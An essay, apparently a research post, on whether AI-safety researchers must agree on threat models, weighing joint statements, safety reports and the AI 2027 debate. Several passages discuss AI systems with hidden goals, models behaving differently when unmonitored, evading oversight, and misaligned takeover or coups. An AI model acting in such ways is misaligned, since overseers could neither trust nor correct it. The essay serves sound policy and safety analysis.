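The Existential Risk Observatory wants to follow its literature review with work towards consensus on threat models. It argues, roughly, that different pathways need different remedies, but researchers often leave their threat models unstated and so talk past each other when they discuss what to do. In *Open internship position + call for collaborations on threat model-dependent alignment*, the Observatory asks how people can converge on a good solution if they aren't clear which problem they are solving. It suspects that policymakers and the public are even more confused than researchers.

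### Testing the argument on two measures

We can test whether researchers can act together without sharing a threat model by looking at specific measures, such as independent audits of leading AI companies by inspectors who can examine unreleased models and internal records. Another is screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that suppliers can refuse to make parts of dangerous pathogens. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists DNA screening among the priorities for biological security.

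Auditing could help against several pathways, because inspectors could test a model for unintended goals, look for secret loyalties to the head of the company that built it, and check safeguards against misuse. Screening DNA orders helps against engineered pandemics, whether a terrorist or a misaligned AI places the order, but does nothing about gradual disempowerment or a coup by people who control an AI army.

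The Observatory's claim that different pathways need different remedies therefore holds for screening, but only partly for auditing. Researchers with different threat models can campaign for the same audit law, but they will disagree over the inspectors' instructions. A researcher who fears misaligned takeover will want to know whether the model behaves differently when it detects no monitoring. One who fears a coup will want to know who can give the model orders, and may be alarmed by a perfectly obedient model. One who expects gradual disempowerment may think the audits examine the wrong things, since every company could pass while people lose their jobs and political influence.

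A proposal for DNA screening makes its threat model obvious, but researchers can easily call for audits without saying what the auditors should look for. The Observatory's claim that researchers often leave their threat models unstated is a personal impression. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists a lack of detailed threat modelling among the gaps in the evidence on loss of control, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* cites an earlier paper that called for more of it. Neither confirms the Observatory's impression, because a stated threat model can still lack detail.

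Stating threat models would clear up some arguments about auditing. Suppose one researcher says audits will prevent a catastrophe by catching AI systems with hidden goals, and another says audits are pointless because AI will make people powerless anyway. Each might accept the other's point after hearing which pathway the other had in mind. But if both fear hidden goals and disagree about whether auditors could find them, they already share a threat model and need evidence about what audits can detect.

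The Observatory's argument therefore supports being clear about threat models more than agreeing on one. Two researchers who fear different catastrophes can know each other's concerns and plan for both catastrophes without agreeing on which is more likely.

### What have researchers agreed to in writing?

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI. The statement doesn't specify how AI could cause extinction, so people who feared a takeover by misaligned AI and people who feared engineered viruses could both sign it.

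People who agreed with only part of the statement could not show that on the list of signatories. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, for example, accepts that misuse of AI could kill huge numbers of people and that extinction by a rogue superintelligence is possible, but considers such an extinction unlikely and questions whether it deserves to be a global priority. Someone with these views might well decline to sign, and readers of the list could not then tell them apart from someone who considers the whole idea absurd.

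Participants had more influence over the text of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). According to the paper, a committee of eight wrote a draft based on the first International AI Safety Report and on lists of research priorities from AI companies and others. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended a conference about the draft, and the organisers revised it several times in response to comments.

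The document groups research by its purpose, such as assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. A method for checking what an AI system can do belongs in the first group, whichever catastrophe a researcher expects it to help prevent. The organisers also left out policy research, so the participants didn't have to agree on whether to slow AI down. They wanted to present points of broad consensus, so the text presumably omits ideas that only a few people supported. The list of contributors doesn't show who had doubts about which priority.

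Disagreement is much easier to see in the International AI Safety Report. More than 30 people wrote it, with Bengio as chair. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. Companies, civil society groups, senior researchers and a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations commented afterwards. The writers decided which comments to accept, and they made no policy recommendations.

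Bengio and colleagues describe three conditions for a severe loss of control: AI systems have the necessary abilities, they tend to use them harmfully, and people deploy them where they have the opportunity to do so. Many takeover stories would fit these conditions. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. They attribute the disagreement to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and how people will deploy it. They don't say how many experts hold each view.

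The report's contributors included both Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI's effects to be more like those of electricity. According to a disclaimer, the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, including Bengio. This probably made it easier for people with such different opinions to take part, but it also means the report isn't evidence of what Narayanan or Hinton believes.

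The most specific of these documents is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026), whose 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper argues that replacing human AI researchers with AI systems could set off an intelligence explosion. Whether progress speeds up depends on *r*, the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because the growth of the AI workforce outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, and fades if *r* is below 1.

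Chan and colleagues cite estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed it. They warn that the estimates are very uncertain, and that shortages of computing power or data, tasks that are hard to automate, and long training runs could all slow progress.

From there, catastrophe could happen in several ways. Society might have too little time to prepare for dangers such as AI-designed viruses, humans might lose control of AI, or a government or company might gain so much power that nobody could check it. The main text doesn't rank these, so the authors could agree on the cause without agreeing on which catastrophe was most likely.

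They state their doubts jointly, writing for example that AI might become superhuman at mathematics and hacking long before it is superhuman at everything else. When 22 people write together that something is uncertain, they may all be moderately unsure, or half may be confident and half sceptical.

### Why a signature is not an independent judgement

Suppose ten researchers will each sign a statement about extinction if they put the risk at 1% or more. Eight put it at 2% and two put it at 60%. All ten sign, so they seem to agree, although their estimates differ by up to a factor of 30. The list of signatures would be the same if all ten had put the risk at 60%.

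People also sign or refuse to sign statements for reasons largely unrelated to the size of the risk. They may admire the other signatories, want to draw attention to a neglected problem, dislike the organisers or worry about their employer. In a survey, researchers can answer without knowing what others said, and a low estimate counts as much as a high one, whereas a list of signatories leaves out everyone who declined.

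The four documents are not independent of each other either. Bengio signed the 2023 statement, helped plan the Singapore Consensus, chaired the International AI Safety Report and co-wrote the September 2026 paper. Sören Mindermann, that paper's last author, was a writing coordinator for the Singapore Consensus and a scientific adviser on the International AI Safety Report. The documents show that certain ideas have wide support, but not that four separate groups reached the same conclusion.

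Organisers of a joint statement could learn more by asking each person privately, before showing them the text, how likely they think each pathway is. They could then publish the anonymous answers next to the signatures. The statement would still help get a government's attention, and readers could see how much the signatories disagreed.

### Common ground between two opposed camps

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in 2025, lists 11 points on which five researchers with conflicting forecasts agree. Three of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, had co-written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress accelerates dramatically once AI automates AI research. The other two, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, had written *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts gradual change like that brought by electricity or the internet.

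The project grew out of a workshop where three of the participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. Nicholas Carlini, another AI researcher, wrote the first draft after talking to both sides, and the others revised it until they were satisfied it represented their views. Under several points, they also explain where they still differ.

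Both sides think that alignment is unsolved and shouldn't be the only defence against misaligned AI. They oppose letting current AI systems control critical infrastructure or nuclear weapons. They want independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and governments with enough expertise to follow what companies are doing. They also agree that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous and that governments should watch for one.

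These causal disputes remain:

- **The source of strong AGI**, by which they mean AI that can do virtually everything as well as top humans. Kapoor and Narayanan think it can't come from a laboratory alone, because AI would have to learn from use in the real world, which takes time. The *AI 2027* authors expect progress to accelerate sharply once AI fully automates AI research.
- **What happens if AI improves itself.** The *AI 2027* authors expect rapid gains, while Kapoor and Narayanan expect obstacles that better technical design can't remove, such as a lack of real-world data.
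- **Whether people can control AI without aligning it.** Kapoor and Narayanan put more faith in other safeguards. The *AI 2027* authors expect those safeguards to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

The two sides also disagree about how to act under uncertainty. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the *AI 2027* side, disputes six of its opponents' theses, including that society should give "speculative" risks a low priority and that it shouldn't prepare for risks that aren't immediate enough. Two people could agree on every step of a pathway and still disagree about whether to spend money on addressing it now. A guide in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, has a section on why it is hard to find a middle ground between the two views.

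Some of the common ground may already have disappeared. In 2025, both sides thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, although the *AI 2027* side agreed only narrowly, with median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". If the title is a fair summary, the two sides now disagree about the near future as well. They can still support the same audits, because they chose policies that made sense to both sides regardless of when strong AGI arrives.

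### Policies that suit several threat models

Researchers can support watching for a secret intelligence explosion without sharing a threat model. Kapoor and Narayanan support it even though they don't expect one, because it would take little effort and the same information about AI companies would help people deal with other problems. Chan and colleagues, who take an intelligence explosion much more seriously, similarly want governments to consider making companies report how much of their AI research they have automated.

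Others have made this case for national strategy. A paper by the research organisation RAND, summarised by Clark in *Import AI 473*, recommends that the United States spend money now to keep its options open, because so much about the path to superintelligence is unknown. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), also published by RAND, argues that humanity needs two things to benefit from AI: a society in which people keep meaningful agency, and enough stability between rival powers to build one. Someone worried about gradual disempowerment and someone worried about war could both support that programme.

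Such policies also allow people to act before they agree. Chan and colleagues point out that safeguards against the abuse of power can take years to establish, and would come too late if work on them began only once extremely advanced AI existed. If researchers take five years to settle on a threat model, a catastrophe could happen before they do.

The difficulty is that some choices help under one threat model and do harm under another. Giving many people access to powerful AI could make a coup harder, because no small group would have a monopoly on it. But it could also put the same AI in the hands of terrorists. Here is an imaginary example in which a government can either require audits or spread access widely, but not both. The figures are changes in the risk of catastrophe, in percentage points:

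| Policy | If the main danger is a coup | If the main danger is misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Require audits | −2 | −2 |
| Spread access widely | −6 | +4 |

If the government considers the two dangers equally likely, audits are the better choice. They reduce the risk by 2 points in either case, while wide access reduces it by only 1 point on average:

50% × (−6) + 50% × 4 = −1

Wide access becomes the better choice if the government is more than 60% sure that the main danger is a coup. If the government could find out which danger was real before choosing, it would widen access if the danger was a coup and require audits if it was the other. This would reduce the risk by an average of 4 points, twice as much as audits alone. But this benefit depends on being right about the danger, and if researchers all agreed on a coup and were wrong, their advice would increase the risk by 4 points.

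Keeping options open doesn't entirely solve this problem, because some decisions are hard to reverse. Bengio and colleagues note that a company can't recall a model after letting the public download it. That seems like a reason to wait, but if the main danger is a coup, waiting may give a small group time to gain an unbeatable lead.

Slowing AI development involves a similar conflict. Someone who fears misaligned takeover may welcome extra years for alignment research, but someone who fears a power grab will ask who would control the slowdown. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed system could let a government hold back every company except its favourite. A country that slowed down alone might also let a rival turn a small military lead into a decisive one. How a slowdown works may therefore matter as much as whether it happens, and a design that most camps can accept would have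 to address more than one pathway to catastrophe.

Whether a policy suits "several models" also depends on which models people consider. Both sides in the *Asterisk* exchange think it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy. A supporter of the gradual disempowerment model might object, since in that model people lose their influence as AI spreads.

### Could the search for consensus suppress minority views?

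A threat model can get little attention even if no one rejects it. The International AI Safety Report's section on loss of control covers "active" cases, such as AI systems that evade human oversight. A footnote mentions "passive" loss of control, in which people come to rely too heavily on AI, and refers readers to a section on human autonomy. But that section is mainly about individuals, with topics such as critical thinking and AI companions, so it doesn't replace an account of how governments might stop needing their citizens.

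The writing group knew about gradual pathways, since it included Kasirzadeh, who developed the accumulative hypothesis, and Raymond Douglas, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The group may have emphasized active loss of control because it had more evidence about it, as laboratories can partly test for it. But policymakers who read only the summary could easily conclude that experts consider gradual pathways less important.

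*Democratising Risk* argues that one influential approach to studying existential risk doesn't represent most people's values, and criticises its threat-based models as simplistic. Asking everyone in a project to agree on threat models may therefore leave out people who would rather start elsewhere, for example with the weaknesses that make a society likely to collapse under any kind of pressure.

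Early consensus would be particularly risky in a field where views change quickly. The 2020 survey of safety researchers included Christiano's two stories but did not list gradual disempowerment as a separate scenario. Christiano has since become more worried about the near future. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer that AI would take off relatively gradually and that people would make it safe. In September 2026, he warned of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

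Regular revision helps with this. Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the consensus a "living document" that is open to further views. A year later, Bengio and colleagues made society's resilience to AI failures and misuse one of their main research areas, because incidents had shown that prevention wasn't enough. But revision helps a minority only if its members are still taking part. Organisers could encourage them to stay by publishing dissenting opinions alongside the main text, as many courts do, with their reasons and the evidence that would change their minds.
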